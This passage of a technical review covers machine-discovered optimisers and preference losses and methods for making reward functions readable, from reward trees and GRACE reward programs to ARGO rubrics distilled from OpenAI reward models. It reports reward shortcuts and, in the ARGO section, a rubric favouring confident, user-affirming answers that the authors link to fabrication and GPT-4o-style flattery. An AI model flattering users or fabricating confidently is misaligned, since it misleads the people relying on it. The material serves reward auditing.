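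- The second gives m = 0.003 − 0.0495 = −0.0465.
- The third gives w = 0.5 − 0.0001·(−1 + 0.5) = 0.50005.

The gradient is positive, so plain gradient descent would have lowered the weight. Lion raised it because the older gradients in m pointed the other way. With g = 0.5 instead, the sum would be 0.005, u would be +1 and the weight would fall to 0.49985. A gradient of 5,000 would give the same new weight, although it would make m very large.

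Chen and colleagues tested Lion widely. A standard image classifier, ViT-B/16, reached 77.44% accuracy on ImageNet when trained with Lion and 75.48% with AdamW. For language models of up to 7.5 billion parameters, trained on a very large dataset, using Lion instead of AdamW made no difference to perplexity. The researchers say Lion probably has no advantage over AdamW when each step uses fewer than 64 examples.

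### What the quality test could miss

Comparing final quality with and without a statement says little about rare events, and line 1 looks like a safeguard against one.

Suppose a model has a single weight whose gradient is always 0.02, so m is also 0.02. Then one faulty batch produces a gradient of −50. Lion's m drops to −0.48, and the weight moves in the wrong direction for the next 310 steps, even though every later gradient is normal. With lines 1 and 6 restored and lr at 1, the faulty gradient would count as only −1.57, and the weight would move the wrong way once and then recover. If no such batch occurred in the comparison runs, removing the clip would not have hurt the results. Engineers often clip gradients outside the optimiser, which would give much the same protection, but a reader of Lion's three lines would not know that the original program included a clip.

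Chen and colleagues tested whether both interpolations are necessary by training with only one, using a factor of 0.9 or 0.99. On a smaller classifier, accuracy was about 78.2% with either factor, compared with 79.46% for Lion and 78.89% for AdamW. None of their reported ablations uses the longer memory's factor of 0.9982. The shorter memory may well be better, since they found that reducing it further made training more stable.

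These differences matter only if you treat Lion as a description of what the search found, because the three-line rule is the one people run.

### A preference loss with a dip

Later searches used language models to write the candidates. In *Discovering Preference Optimization Algorithms with and for Large Language Models*, Lu, Chan and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 for losses that train a chatbot directly on preference pairs. GPT-4 used the scores of its earlier attempts to write new ones, as o3-mini later did for Goldie and colleagues. It made about 100 attempts. To score each one, the researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model with the loss and had GPT-4 grade the model's answers to 80 questions.

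These losses depend on ρ, which measures how far training has moved the model towards the preferred response in a pair and away from the rejected one. It is zero at the start. The usual loss, from Direct Preference Optimization, is log(1 + e^(−βρ)), which falls steadily as ρ rises. The loss that Lu and colleagues singled out, DiscoPOP, takes seven statements of code. With β = 0.05, the value used in the search, it is

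loss = (1 − σ(ρ))·log(1 + e^(−0.05ρ)) + σ(ρ)·e^(−0.05ρ)

where σ(ρ) = 1/(1 + e^(−ρ)) rises from 0 to 1. The formula blends the usual loss with an exponential one.

| ρ | −10 | −2.37 | 0 | 1.44 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiscoPOP's loss | 0.974 | 0.786 | 0.847 | 0.878 | 0.607 |

Between −2.37 and 1.44 the loss rises with ρ, so in this range training pushes the model towards the rejected response. Every pair starts inside the range. (The paper calls the gradient at the start negative, but the slope of the printed formula there is about +0.04.)

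Lu and colleagues suggest that the dip might trap pairs with unreliable labels. In a test on film reviews, 1.35% of the training pairs ended up between the two turning points. The two responses in these pairs differed in quality by 0.98 on average, compared with 3.9 for all other pairs, so their labels were probably harder to get right.

The evidence for this explanation is weaker than it looks. The paper gives an average difference of 1.14 for the 92% of pairs above the range and 4.09 for the 6% below it, but these figures combine to 3.9 only if the two averages are swapped. In that case, the pairs below the range, which the model still ranks wrongly, are almost as close in quality as the trapped ones. Close pairs are hard to learn with any loss, so the dip may play no part in trapping pairs. The paper also doesn't explain how most pairs get past the rise in the loss.

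On the benchmark used for the search, DiscoPOP came sixth of the seven new losses listed. The top-ranked loss did worse than the usual loss on a second chat benchmark, where DiscoPOP won 13.2% of comparisons with GPT-4, against 11.2% for the usual loss. On summarisation, DiscoPOP scored slightly below the usual loss. Lu and colleagues chose DiscoPOP partly because it did consistently well on these further tasks, so the tasks are no longer an independent check on it. *Meta-Learning Objectives for Preference Optimization* (2024) instead learns a loss on simulated robots and transfers it to language models.

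Reading the code did expose a fault. β is supposed to scale ρ before any other calculation, but GPT-4's code for DiscoPOP and four other losses used the unscaled ρ in places, so changing β would also have changed the shape of the loss. Lu and colleagues corrected this for the film-review test, but training still failed when β was 0.01 or less, or 2.5 or more. At 0.01, the model wrote mostly negative reviews when it was supposed to write positive ones.

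### Whole reinforcement-learning algorithms

*Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models* (Sygkounas, Loutfi and Persson, 2026) describes a search that could rewrite almost everything except the policy network and its optimiser. GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Opus rewrote or combined existing programs, and each candidate went through 25 full training runs on five simple control tasks. Each of the ten generations took about 30 hours on four GPUs. GPT-5.2 produced the two best programs.

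These programs are much longer than Lion. The first, CG-FPD, trains a network to predict what the agent's actions will lead to. It uses that network to score imagined sequences of actions, refines the best ones and trains the policy to copy their first action. It also adds penalties for smoothness, diversity and stability. The paper describes the program in text and equations without printing the code. Even with the full code, an auditor would still have to interpret the neural network that produces the scores, which changes during training.

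The prompt had forbidden imitation learning and cross-entropy methods, which repeatedly resample around the best candidates. CG-FPD still plans with a cross-entropy method and trains its policy to imitate the plans. Its name stands for "Confidence-Guided Forward Policy Distillation" in the body of the paper and "Cross-Entropy Guided Fractal Plan Distillation" in the appendix. Sygkounas and colleagues say that both winners recombine known mechanisms.

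They tested the winners on the five original tasks and five new ones. On Swimmer, a simulated swimming robot, CG-FPD scored 248, against 95 for PPO. On Walker2d, a walking robot, it scored 1,604, against 3,163 for PPO and 4,595 for SAC, another standard algorithm. These figures come from the peak of each training run, and performance often fell afterwards. To study why CG-FPD works, they added an estimate of long-term reward, which its planner lacks. Peak scores fell on all three tasks they report, but results varied less between runs. Most of the parts CG-FPD already has remain untested.

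### Short formulas for small networks

In July 2026, Finkelstein and Brum found formulas that are far shorter. Each is an expression tree of depth 5, so it fits on a line or two. The formulas beat the best tuned optimiser in 25 of 30 cases, but the tests were also much smaller, with every network trained for just ten passes through its data. Four of the five failures involved the largest of the three networks.

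The tuned optimisers might have done better with a wider range of settings. In 18 of the 30 cases, the winning standard rule used the largest learning rate allowed or, for AdaDelta, the largest allowed value of a constant that affects its step size. Adam never won, but its learning rate could not exceed 0.0001, a tenth of its usual default.

The formulas have no common structure, and nobody has explained why they work. One form that appeared in two cases sets the new weight to a constant plus a multiple of the running average of gradients. As printed, it doesn't contain the old weight. Such a formula takes seconds to read, but it is hard to see why it should train a network, or whether it would still work after the tenth pass.

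### Readable but not fully understood

Even Lion, the most thoroughly tested of these rules, was published without a full explanation of why it works. Chen and colleagues suggest that taking the sign adds noise, which discourages the model from fitting its training data too closely. They report that a classifier trained with Lion had a higher training loss than one trained with AdamW but better accuracy on new images, which fits their explanation but doesn't rule out others. *Evolving Deep Learning Optimizers* (2025) describes a separate search that also found sign-based updates, which is some evidence that they work but doesn't explain why.

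*Muon Optimizes Under Spectral Norm Constraints* (2025) analyses Lion-K, a family of rules that includes Lion. According to the paper, it is not obvious why these rules minimise their objective, because the objective can increase along the way. Its proof, modelled on an earlier one, shows that the rules minimise a different quantity in the limit of very small steps. Proving this took mathematicians real work, even though the code is only three lines long.

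Readable code is still much easier to work with than a network. People can edit it and test it one line at a time, as Chen and colleagues did with the two interpolations. According to the survey *Development of Deep Learning Optimizers* (2025), Lion's abrupt switch between −1 and +1 can prevent some models from converging, and a later version called RLion uses the smoother arctangent function instead.

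People can also work out consequences that no experiment has shown. In Lion's third line, the sign term can move a weight away from zero by at most lr, while the decay pulls it back by lr·λ·w. The two cancel when the weight reaches 1/λ, so a weight that starts below that size can never exceed it, whatever the gradients are. For one of their image classifiers, Chen and colleagues set λ to 10, which keeps every such weight between −0.1 and 0.1 throughout training.

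## Reward functions for simulated control written as trees and programs

Reward functions are much easier to write as code when their inputs already have names. A chat reward model receives only text, but a simulator can report speed, altitude and distance at every step. Bewley, Lawry and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Learning with Trees*, used this reward for a simulated jet that chases another:

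reward = −( |distance − 20| + 10·(line-of-sight error) + 5·|roll| + penalty )

The penalty is 100 when the altitude is below 50, and zero otherwise. Anyone can see from the formula that the pilot should stay 20 units from the other jet, keep it in view, fly upright and not drop below 50. Choosing the terms and numbers is harder. Bewley and colleagues spent several hours on this reward and two others, and many alternatives would have been equally reasonable.

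Researchers often learn a reward function from preference pairs or demonstrations, usually by training a neural network, which is hard to read. They can instead learn a readable reward tree or reward program directly from the data, without distilling a neural network first.

### What neural rewards had learned

*Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (Michaud, Gleave and Russell, 2020) is an early study that shows what can go wrong in a reward function nobody can read. The researchers trained small networks to predict the reward in simple image-based games. The networks learned from the true reward values, which should be easier than learning from people's choices.

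In one game, an agent earned 1 for reaching a goal block and 0 otherwise. The network received the picture before each move and the picture after it. Michaud and colleagues measured how strongly each pixel affected the output and found that the network mostly ignored the first picture. But the agent covers the goal when it arrives, so only the first picture shows where the goal was. They guessed that the network was paying 1 whenever it could see no goal, and they tested this with pictures made by hand:

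- With the goal removed entirely, the output was close to 1, although the agent had reached nothing.
- With two goals and the agent on one of them, the output was close to 0.
- With many goals, the output was negative.

The shortcut gives the right answer in ordinary play. It would fail badly in a game with an object that deletes the goals, because the reward would send the agent to that object.

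In the Atari game Seaquest, the network relied mainly on the score display, which changes at the moment the player earns a reward. In Breakout, the display updates one step late, and the network tracked the ball instead.

Agents could still behave well when the network's outputs were wrong. In a version of the first game with two goals, the outputs were far from the true reward, but agents trained on them did almost as well as agents trained on the true reward. The network's output was about 0 at a goal and slightly lower elsewhere, so reaching a goal was still the best option.

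### From preference pairs to a tree

Bewley and Lecue (2021), in *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions*, introduced the reward tree. Each branch of the tree is a yes-or-no test on the current step, such as whether the altitude is below 50, and each path ends in a leaf with a fixed reward. The tree is learned from preferences between pairs of trajectories, which are recordings of whole episodes.

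1. Give each trajectory an overall score, chosen so that the scores explain the labels as well as possible.
2. Divide each score equally among the trajectory's steps.
3. Set each leaf's reward to the average share of all the steps that fall into it.
4. Grow the tree by repeatedly adding the question that most improves the fit.
5. Remove questions one at a time, and keep the version that best balances fit against size.

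Suppose a person watches two flights of four steps each and prefers flight A.

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altitude in flight A | 80 | 70 | 60 | 55 |
| Altitude in flight B | 80 | 60 | 40 | 30 |

With the scaling that Bewley and colleagues use, A scores 8 and B scores 0, so each step of A has a share of 2 and each step of B has a share of 0. A tree with a single leaf gives every step the average, 1. Both flights then total 4, so the tree doesn't distinguish them.

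Splitting the steps at an altitude of 50 creates two leaves. The low leaf contains two steps, both from B, so its reward is 0. The high leaf contains four steps from A and two from B, so its reward is (4×2 + 2×0)/6 = 1.33. Flight A now totals 5.33 and flight B 2.67, which agrees with the label.

The same example shows how a tree can split on the wrong feature. Suppose A also flew faster than B at every step. A split on speed would put all of A's steps in a leaf worth 2 and all of B's in a leaf worth 0. Bewley and Lecue choose the split that leaves the least variation within leaves, measured by the sum of squared differences from each leaf's average. Splitting on altitude lowers this sum from 8 to 5.33 and splitting on speed lowers it to 0, so their method would choose speed. Bewley and colleagues later switched to counting how many labels the tree gets wrong. By that count the two splits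 tie, because either one makes the tree match the only label. Showing which feature the person cares about would take more comparisons, such as one between a slow, high flight and a fast, low one.

### Faults in the trees

Bewley and Lecue tested the method on four tasks: balancing a pendulum, landing a spacecraft, crossing a maze to reach food, and driving a car around obstacles to a goal. Each task needed about 600 labels, which would take a person roughly an hour to provide. When a program produced the labels from the true reward, the resulting agents matched or nearly matched agents trained on that reward. With labels from 62 survey participants, the pendulum and spacecraft agents still did well, but the maze and car agents did not.

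The car's tree begins sensibly, with the highest reward for being very close to the goal and a smaller one for being fairly close. When the car is farther away, the tree penalises it for leaving a narrow corridor around the starting position. Inside the corridor, the tree rewards the car for facing away from the goal.

Bewley and Lecue traced both mistakes to the recorded drives. The car always started facing the same way, so in most successful drives it went straight ahead and stayed in the corridor. In many successful drives it also turned away from the goal to get around an obstacle, while in many failed ones it drove straight at the goal and got stuck. Because every step of a good drive receives an equal share of the credit, facing away from the goal looked like good driving.

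They used the tree to explain a failure they had already noticed in the agents' behaviour. But the faulty questions were in the tree before any agent trained on it, so an auditor could have caught them then.

The spacecraft task had a similar problem in a second experiment, where one person gave feedback while the agent was learning. In one run, the reward stopped changing after 100 episodes. The tree rewarded being near the ground at any speed, and the agent crashed. When Bewley and Lecue spread the same number of labels over 190 episodes, the person could react to the fast descents. The new tree penalised falling faster than 0.55, and the landings became softer.

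### Trees compared with neural networks

Bewley and colleagues later compared trees with neural rewards on three tasks with a simulated jet: following another aircraft in formation, chasing one, and landing. The inputs were 30 named features. They trained both kinds of reward on 1,000 labels for 200 trajectories. A program produced the labels from a known true reward.

The table gives the median regret over ten runs. Zero means the agent did as well as one that had the true reward, and 1 means it did no better than random actions. A negative value means it did better than the agent with the true reward.

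| Task | Neural network | Tree grown on label errors | Tree grown on variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow | 0.000 | 0.120 | 0.284 |
| Chase | −0.030 | 0.040 | 0.126 |
| Land | 0.014 | 0.050 | 0.062 |

The better kind of tree therefore lost between 4% and 12% of the distance between the true reward and random behaviour. The loss was largest on Follow, which has the simplest true reward, a weighted sum of three features. Each leaf of a tree gives a fixed reward, so a tree can only approximate a slope in steps. A weighted sum would have been shorter than the tree and could have matched the true reward exactly, so much of the loss on Follow probably comes from choosing a tree rather than from requiring a readable reward.

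On Follow and Land, the trees grown on label errors predicted the labels better than the networks did, but agents trained with the trees performed worse. Accuracy on preference pairs is therefore not enough to choose between two rewards. Both kinds of reward still performed well with a quarter of the data, and with up to about 20% of the labels wrong.

The trees had around 20 leaves, few enough for a person to check them all. The best tree for Chase had 17. It had found the altitude limit of 50, and its agents broke the limit in only 8 of 500 flights. Reading it also revealed several faults:

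- The smallest distance in any question is 43.3, although the ideal is 20. The distance questions therefore treat a gap of 40, the ideal gap and a near-collision alike.
- One leaf, for jets more than 73 units away, rests on a single step from one good flight. Its reward is too high.
- Another leaf mixes ordinary steps with a few very bad ones. Bewley and colleagues suggest that it needs a further question, perhaps about altitude.

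Because of faults like the last one, an auditor who finds a safety rule in a tree still has to check that the rule applies on every path.

An auditor can also trace a tree's rewards back to the data. The low reward for flying below 50 is based on 30 steps from four flights. In 49 labels, a flight that entered this leaf was compared with one that entered the neighbouring leaf, and it lost every time. A program produced these labels, so the study doesn't show how well the method would capture a real pilot's preferences.

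### Programs written from demonstrations

In *GRACE*, Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues (2025) had language models write rewards as Python code using demonstrations by an expert, which could be a person or a program. The data included no preference labels or description of the task's true reward.

1. Show the language model some expert trajectories and ask for several reward programs.
2. Score each program by how well it gives high rewards to expert states and low rewards to others.
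3. Show the model one of the better programs with examples it got wrong, and ask for a corrected version. Keep the best programs and repeat.
4. Train an agent on the best program, add the agent's trajectories to the bad examples, and search again.

Sapora and colleagues used step 4 only for simulated robots. They compared GRACE with GAIL and AIRL, two methods that learn a neural reward from demonstrations. In BabyAI, a set of small mazes with written instructions, GRACE used 8 expert trajectories per task and GAIL used 2,000. The first four rows below are success rates in BabyAI, and the rest are average returns for simulated robots. Ranges cover the results with two language models.

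| Task | Agent trained on true reward | GRACE | Best neural reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open two doors | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.37 |
| Open the door that matches the key | 0.79 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Place an object between two others | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Many tasks with one reward | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.31 |
| Hopper | 2,212 | 2,106–2,143 | 2,056 |
| Ant | 6,239 | 5,707–6,085 | 5,521 |
| Humanoid | 6,455 | 5,809–5,921 | 6,521 |

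Compared with the neural rewards, GRACE did worst on Humanoid, which has the most complicated body. Sapora and colleagues suspect that language models reason poorly about long lists of numbers. GRACE also learned rewards for three clock tasks on a simulated Android phone.

Sapora and colleagues checked the programs on held-out trajectories, where the rewards for BabyAI reached perfect accuracy. But the search for the two-door task often proposed a program that ignored the order in which the agent had to open the doors. The test data probably contained few cases that could reveal this mistake, because the bad examples in BabyAI came from untrained agents, which would rarely open both doors in the wrong order. A program for sorting coloured balls sometimes rewarded picking up and dropping both balls, wherever they landed. They say that adding a suitable bad example easily fixes such errors.

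### Reading the generated code

The paper includes two of the final programs in full, and both behave in unexpected ways. The program for setting a phone timer searches the instruction for digits and assumes 60 seconds if it finds none. It would therefore give full reward to a one-minute timer when the instruction is "set a timer for half an hour". Testing would reveal this only if a test case gave the duration in words, but a careful reader can see it in the code.

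The program for Hopper, a one-legged robot, is harder to check because it refers to its inputs only by number. According to one comment, the program gives a "strong bonus" when features 0 and 1 are negative, but the code adds twice the negative value, which is a penalty. A later line subtracts another half. In total, a value of −1 in feature 0 lowers the reward by 2.5 and a value of +1 lowers it by 2, so the program penalises negative values more than positive ones. Agents trained on it still did nearly as well as agents trained on the true reward. The comments in a generated program may not match what the code does, so an auditor has to work through the arithmetic.

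Other recent systems address parts of this problem. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) has a language model match each numbered input to a name before writing any code, then tests whether the code runs and returns output of the right type and shape. Such tests are useful, since *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language* (2026) found that code written in one attempt often had syntax errors or referred to nonexistent variables. But they would not catch a penalty mislabelled as a bonus in a comment.

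Generated rewards can also be shorter than hand-written ones. In *Text2Touch* (2025), which studied robot hands with touch sensing, the generated rewards used about a tenth of the variables and a quarter of the lines of a human-written reward, and trained better agents. Longer tasks tend to need more complicated reward code, according to *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models* (2026), which splits a task into short stages and writes a simpler reward for each.

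### Few conversions of existing neural rewards

All these programs are new rewards. Nobody appears to have published a method in 2025 or 2026 that converts an existing neural reward for simulated control into a tree, formula or program. *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (2026) comes close, because one of its methods infers symbolic formulas about a hidden reward function, but that function need not be a neural network. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (2025) and *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) distil policies rather than rewards.

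Russell and Santos (2019) fitted decision trees to given reward functions and used the trees to rank features by importance. In *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, Jenner and Gleave (2022) transformed learned rewards into simpler ones with the same best policy before plotting them. For example, a reward can include a bonus for moving closer to the goal and an equal penalty for moving away without changing which policy is best. Removing such terms makes the reward easier to read, although its outputs no longer match the original's.

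One likely reason for the shortage is that people who work with simulators can usually train a readable reward from scratch.

### Rudin's case for training the readable model

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that people should use interpretable models, rather than surrogates that explain black boxes, whenever the stakes are high. If a surrogate matched its teacher perfectly, nobody would need the teacher. Otherwise, the surrogate is wrong about the teacher for some inputs, such as 10% of them if the two agree 90% of the time, and its reader may not know which.

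Rudin adds that a surrogate can match a model's outputs and still explain them incorrectly. For example, a model might predict rearrest from a person's age and criminal record. Both are correlated with race in the data, so a surrogate that uses race could make similar predictions, and a reader would wrongly conclude that the model uses race.

Rudin also disputes the common belief that readable models must be less accurate, at least for data with meaningful features. In one example, a list of three rules based on age, sex and past offences predicted rearrest about as well as COMPAS, a commercial score with more than 130 factors. Rudin proposes that for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy a black box when a readable model performs equally well. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) describes a stricter version, in which the deployer must prove that no readable model of similar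 accuracy exists.

Simulated control is a favourable test for readable rewards because its inputs have names, but the results are mixed. Code beat neural rewards in BabyAI with far less data, but on Humanoid the better GRACE result was 9% below the best neural one. The jet trees were worse than the networks on all three tasks, so those trees would not have ruled out the networks under Rudin's proposed rule. A weighted sum might have ruled them out on Follow if someone had tried one. A readable model may seem less accurate only because nobody has found the right form yet, and Rudin acknowledges that finding it takes time and expertise.

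This drawback is harder to avoid when the inputs are images. Sapora and colleagues give the example of "navigate to the cat", where someone would have to define a cat in code. They suggest letting the program call a small neural network for that part, but that part would then be unreadable again.

A surrogate must be wrong somewhere, but it can still be useful if someone can measure where and by how much. Testing on a grid of points works for LPO's two inputs, but for the jet's 30 features, a grid with only ten values per feature would have 10³⁰ points.

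Rudin's advice helps least when a neural reward has already trained an agent that people are using. A new tree learned from the same preference pairs could be a better reward for the next agent, but it would not show what the old network had rewarded. An auditor has to study the old network itself to find that out.

Michaud and colleagues preferred to examine the network directly because a simplified model may leave out the failures that matter for safety. In their first game, for example, a tree fitted to ordinary play could easily represent the network as giving a reward of 1 when the agent reaches the goal, and it would match the network on almost every move. An auditor could still use the tree as a hypothesis and test it as Michaud and colleagues did, by removing the goal from the image and checking whether the network still gives the reward.

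## OpenAI's rubrics distilled from chat reward models

A chat reward model takes text as input rather than named variables. A formula distilled from it could therefore use only features that someone had measured first, such as the number of words or headings, and would miss most of what makes one answer better than another.

Sodhi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models*, therefore distilled OpenAI reward models into rubrics, using a method they call ARGO (Automated Rubric Grader Optimization). Their surrogate consists of a human-readable rubric and a fixed language model, the judge, that applies it. Given a prompt and two responses, the judge writes out its reasoning and selects the response that is better under the rubric.

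### Matching the reward model's probabilities

For each preference pair, the reward model gives a probability p that the first response is better, and the judge gives its own probability q. ARGO looks for the rubric that makes the average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two as small as possible:

KL = p·ln(p/q) + (1 − p)·ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

The divergence is zero when q equals p and grows as q moves away from p. If the reward model gives 0.9 and the judge gives 0.6, the divergence is 0.9·ln(1.5) + 0.1·ln(0.25) = 0.365 − 0.139, or about 0.23 nats (the unit for natural logarithms).

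| Reward model | Judge | Same winner? | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.60 | Yes | 0.23 |
| 0.55 | 0.45 | No | 0.02 |
| 0.90 | 0.40 | No | 0.55 |

The penalty is about eleven times larger in the first row, where the judge understates a strong preference, than in the second, where it picks the other side of a near tie. But Sodhi and colleagues report their results as accuracy, which measures only how often the judge and the reward model choose the same winner. By that measure, the judge succeeds in the first row and fails in the second. Since they don't publish the final divergence, nobody outside OpenAI can tell how well the judge reproduces the strength of the reward model's preferences.

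### The training loop

PySR changes formulas at random and keeps the better ones. ARGO trains another language model, the policy, to write better rubrics.

1. The policy writes a batch of candidate rubrics. Each one usually lists criteria, describes them and explains how to score a response.
2. The judge applies each rubric to a set of training pairs. The average agreement with the reward model becomes the rubric's score.
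3. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy so that it becomes more likely to write rubrics like the high-scoring ones.
4. A review of the last round's attempts goes into the policy's next prompt, with notes on what worked and what didn't.

Accuracy on held-out pairs improved during training, both for the best rubric and for the average of the top 50. Rewriting the prompt in step 4 produced separate gains.

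The objective does not penalise length, unlike the one used in the search for a formula. If rubrics become simpler during training, it is because simpler rubrics help the judge match the reward model.

### Two groups of users and a web-page model

Sodhi and colleagues applied ARGO to two chat reward models. One had learned from Population A, people similar to ordinary ChatGPT users, and the other from Population B, experts who knew more about OpenAI's policies. The published excerpts from the rubrics differ in several ways:

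| | Population A | Population B |
|---|---|---|
| Listed first | Addressing the request directly | Delivering exactly what the user asked for, with few extras |
| Accuracy | Fourth of eight categories | Second of six |
| Safety | No category | Fifth of six |
| Tone | Warm, confident, affirms the user's view | Natural, without too much validation |
| Unrequested suggestions | Welcome when appropriate | Penalised when they overshadow the answer |
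| Refusals | Penalised when overcautious | Best kept under 60 words |

In Population A's rubric, concrete deliverables such as code, lists and names are "highly valued even if minor inaccuracies". The rubric also favours accepting the user's premise over questioning it. Sodhi and colleagues warn that training on this reward could produce a model that confidently supplies whatever people request, and whose fabrications are more common and harder to notice. They compare the risk to the excessive flattery OpenAI saw in GPT-4o.

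These are useful leads for auditors, but each still needs a direct test. To test the preference for confidence, for example, they could rewrite cautious answers in a confident tone without changing the facts and check whether the reward model's scores rise. The 60-word limit on refusals would be even easier to test. Sodhi and colleagues report no such experiments on the chat models.

The two populations saw different prompts and responses, so their rubrics may differ partly because of this material and not only because of the people. Scoring the same pairs with both reward models would show whether the models disagree about the same answers.

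A third case used reward models trained on people's judgements of how web pages look. Each pair of pages had the same content but different designs. The resulting rubric gave the most weight to content quality, layout and typography, and less to usability and reliability. In the published example, the reward model gave a higher score to the page with the stronger layout, even though some of that page's buttons were broken. One would expect this from raters judging appearance, but it becomes a problem if a team uses the score to train a model to build working websites. Sodhi and colleagues suggest adding a separate signal for whether a page works.

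### What 76% accuracy measures

On Population A, rubrics trained to match the reward model reached about 76% accuracy on held-out pairs, compared with about 64% for rubrics trained on the raw labels (the users' own choices).

The 76% is the share of pairs on which the judge and the reward model picked the same winner. Sodhi and colleagues don't state whether the 64% measures agreement with the reward model or with the users. If it is the reward model, the raw-label rubrics were trained on the users' choices but tested against the reward model's, so a lower score would be expected. If it is the users, noise in their choices could explain the whole gap. Suppose a rubric agrees with the reward model on 76% of pairs, and the users' choices differ from the reward model's on a random 23%. The rubric then agrees with the users on 0.76 × 0.77 + 0.24 × 0.23 = 64% of pairs, so a single rubric could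 produce both figures.

Sodhi and colleagues similarly explain that the reward model smooths over noisy human choices, which gives the rubrics a cleaner signal to fit. Whether or not this explanation is correct, the reward model's own outputs are the right target for rubrics used to audit it.

A more serious gap is that Sodhi and colleagues don't report how often a judge with no rubric matches the reward model. Guessing would give 50%, but a capable judge would probably do much better, because its standards for a good answer overlap with the reward model's. If this baseline were 74%, the rubric's text would account for very little of the match.

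Several things could explain the remaining 24%. Some of the pairs must be near ties, where either verdict is reasonable. In others, the judge may have misapplied a sound rubric. A single rubric for all of chat also can't describe preferences that apply only to, say, legal documents. The most worrying possibility is a preference that the rubric doesn't state. Population A's rubric rewards "unique phrasing where valuable", and a line like that could conceal a bonus for creature metaphors, like the one behind ChatGPT's goblins.

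An auditor could narrow this down by sorting the disagreements by the reward model's confidence. A pair that it scores at 0.95 is worth reading if the judge chose the other response, while a disagreement at 0.52 needs no explanation. Very rare preferences could still be missed, since they barely affect an average over all pairs.

### Rules taken from preference labels

Other researchers have extracted rules from the preference labels themselves. Constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic, gives a language model written principles for judging responses. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, work backwards from the judgements to the principles:

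1. Show a language model one preference pair with its label, and ask for principles that would explain the choice. Repeat for every pair.
2. Group similar principles together.
3. Keep one principle from each group.
4. Ask the model which response each principle favours in every pair, or whether the principle is irrelevant, and compare the answers with the labels.
5. Discard principles that don't help, along with any that apply to fewer than 10% of pairs. Keep the best few, usually five.

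Steps 4 and 5 matter most. When Findeis and colleagues picked principles at random instead, agreement with the labels fell on all four datasets, in one case from 84% to 31%.

The method can expose biases in the data. On two large collections of chat preferences, the principle of choosing the response that is "overly lengthy and lacks brevity" applied to 97% of pairs and predicted the label in 57% to 58% of those, which indicates a weak but widespread preference. On AlpacaEval, a set of 648 pairs labelled by people, a preference for numbered lists applied to only 12% of pairs but predicted the label in 73% of those.

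The 10% threshold is a poor fit for a safety audit. In their main experiment, Findeis and colleagues extracted principles from 65 pairs and kept only those that applied to at least seven. A rule about refusing to help with weapons would rarely apply that often in ordinary chat data. It could in a dataset built around dangerous requests, and in one such dataset the method did recover principles against promoting illegal actions.

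Repeated runs also gave different principles. Only three of six runs on AlpacaEval produced a principle that favoured verbose or redundant answers, so a single run had an even chance of missing it. Findeis and colleagues warn that different sets of principles can fit the labels equally well, and that finding no harmful principle doesn't mean the data is free of harmful bias. The same caution applies to ARGO's published excerpts, which come from one top rubric for each population. Criteria that recur across all of the top 50 rubrics would be stronger evidence.

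In *AutoRule*, Wang and Xiong (2025) had the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 explain why the preferred response in each pair was better, extract rules from its own reasoning and merge the duplicates. They got 25 rules from 256 examples in UltraFeedback, a dataset labelled by a language model, and 20 from MT-Bench, labelled by human experts.

| | ARGO | Inverse Constitutional AI | AutoRule |
|---|---|---|---|
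| Source of the preferences | A reward model | People's labels | Labels from people or a language model |
| Output | One rubric | About five principles | 20 or 25 rules |
| Agreement with the source | About 76% | 68.5% on AlpacaEval | 66.6–85.5% per rule on UltraFeedback, 72.2–86.7% on MT-Bench |

AutoRule's percentages aren't comparable with the others, because Wang and Xiong tested each rule separately and counted only the pairs where only one response satisfied it.

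They also used the rules for training. A small language model answers yes or no to each rule, and the share of rules satisfied, multiplied by ten and shifted, is added to the score from an ordinary reward model. With 25 rules, each is worth 0.4 points. The rule about ethics, legal compliance and professional advice agreed with the labels in 80.9% of the pairs it separated, the third-highest figure of the 25. Yet breaking it lowers the score by the same amount as breaking the rule on conciseness, whose agreement rate was 67.4%.

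The list of rules leaves out part of the reward. Wang and Xiong told the small model to answer yes only if the response satisfied the rule and was concise, so conciseness affects all 25 answers. Someone who read only the rules would badly underestimate how much conciseness matters.

The trained model had a length-adjusted win rate of 21.6% against GPT-4 Turbo, compared with 16.8% for the best baseline. Two versions without the multiplication by ten scored 14.5% and 16.5%, so the gain depended on giving the rules enough weight relative to the reward model.

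These rules don't show what an existing reward model rewards, and neither do reward trees learned from preference pairs or the rubrics in *Auto-Rubric* (2025). *Auto-Rubric* extracts its rubrics from as few as 70 labelled samples and reports performance that rivals or exceeds that of fully trained reward models. An auditor could adapt all three methods by replacing the original labels with the audited reward model's choices.

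### The disappearing safety gates

ARGO's rubrics for Population B changed a great deal during training, and the treatment of safety changed with them.

| Training steps | How the rubrics handled safety |
|---|---|
| 0–199 | A gate: instructions that help someone cause harm cap the overall score at 3, whatever else is good about the response |
| 200–599 | A category worth 5% of the score by default, with a separate profile for sensitive topics |
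| 600–999 | A category that favours refusing unsafe requests, with most gates and weights gone |

The early rubrics had similar gates for invented citations and for false claims such as having just checked the latest data.

Whether safety is a gate or a 5% weight can decide which answer wins. Suppose a harmful answer scores 1 out of 10 on safety and 9 on everything else, while a refusal scores 10 on safety and 5 on everything else. With a 5% weight, the harmful answer wins 8.6 to 5.25. The gate caps the harmful answer's score at 3, so it loses. Without a gate, safety would need a weight of about 31% for the refusal to win. The middle rubrics did switch to their safety profile for topics such as violent wrongdoing, but the published excerpt doesn't give that profile's weights.

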